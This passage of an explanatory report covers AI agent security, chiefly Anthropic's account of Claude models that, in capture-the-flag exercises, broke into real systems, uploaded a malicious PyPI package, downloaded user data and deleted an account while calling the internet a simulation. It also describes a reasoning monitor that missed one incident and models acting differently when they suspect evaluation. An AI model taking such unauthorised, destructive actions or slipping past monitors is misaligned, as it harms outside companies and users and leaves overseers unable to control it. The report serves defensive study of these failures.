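Users can read a skill's files before installing it, but few would recognise an attack in a long string of encoded characters. Once the data has been stolen, a transcript may show that the agent ran a script, but not what the script sent.

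The repository had no effective check. If the operator had turned on OpenClaw's sandbox and left its network off, a skill running inside it couldn't have sent data out directly. For skills that need the internet, an operator could allow connections only to the necessary addresses. Neither measure helps if the installation commands run on the user's real machine, so the sandbox has to cover installation too, or someone has to check the skill first.

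### Models that took the internet for a simulation

AI companies test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which the model must break into a target machine and find hidden text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products.

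| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a leaked login to enter a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into neighbouring systems | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
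| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and deleted a user account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, then entered an outside system | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such signs for only about 1% of its actions. It interpreted most of the other signs as part of the simulation.

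Anthropic also replayed the session from a point just before the model committed to the upload. When evidence of a real system was added, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model still looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

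Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission to use the company's website because it could reach the site from the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. In replays of this incident, the model interacted with the site about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the site carried a notice that access wasn't permitted, and to zero after a direct note from the operator.

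Anthropic inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Yue's instruction reportedly disappeared from the conversation, but this reminder was still there and the model increasingly acted against it. An operator who needs a limit to hold for hours should therefore enforce it in code.

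Two of the models might have stopped if they had been able to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. In replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This fits the *AURA-Eval* result that unsafe actions are more common when a task can't be done safely. A working way to quit would be easy to add to most open frameworks.

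### Whether anyone was watching

Anthropic had transcripts detailed enough to reconstruct all four incidents, but it discovered the incidents only by searching afterwards. It didn't discover the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later scan of 481 million found no further cases of similar severity.

The exercises also lacked a list of systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents. However, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

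Some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well. In such a test, the network could block every address not on an approved list.

Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. Claude Code's automated reviewer would have blocked two of them, and newer monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. That failure supports Claude Code's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from its reviewer.

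People can make the same mistake when reading a trace. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its statements.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

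The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often consider that they may be under evaluation. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, benchmarks such as *BARC-Bench* may make it look safer than it is. A model that mistakes real work for a test may also take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Operators of open frameworks can create the same confusion on a smaller scale, for example by telling an agent it is in a test account and then connecting it to a live one. Giving the agent a copy of the mailbox or a read-only login would protect the real account whether or not the agent believes the account is real.
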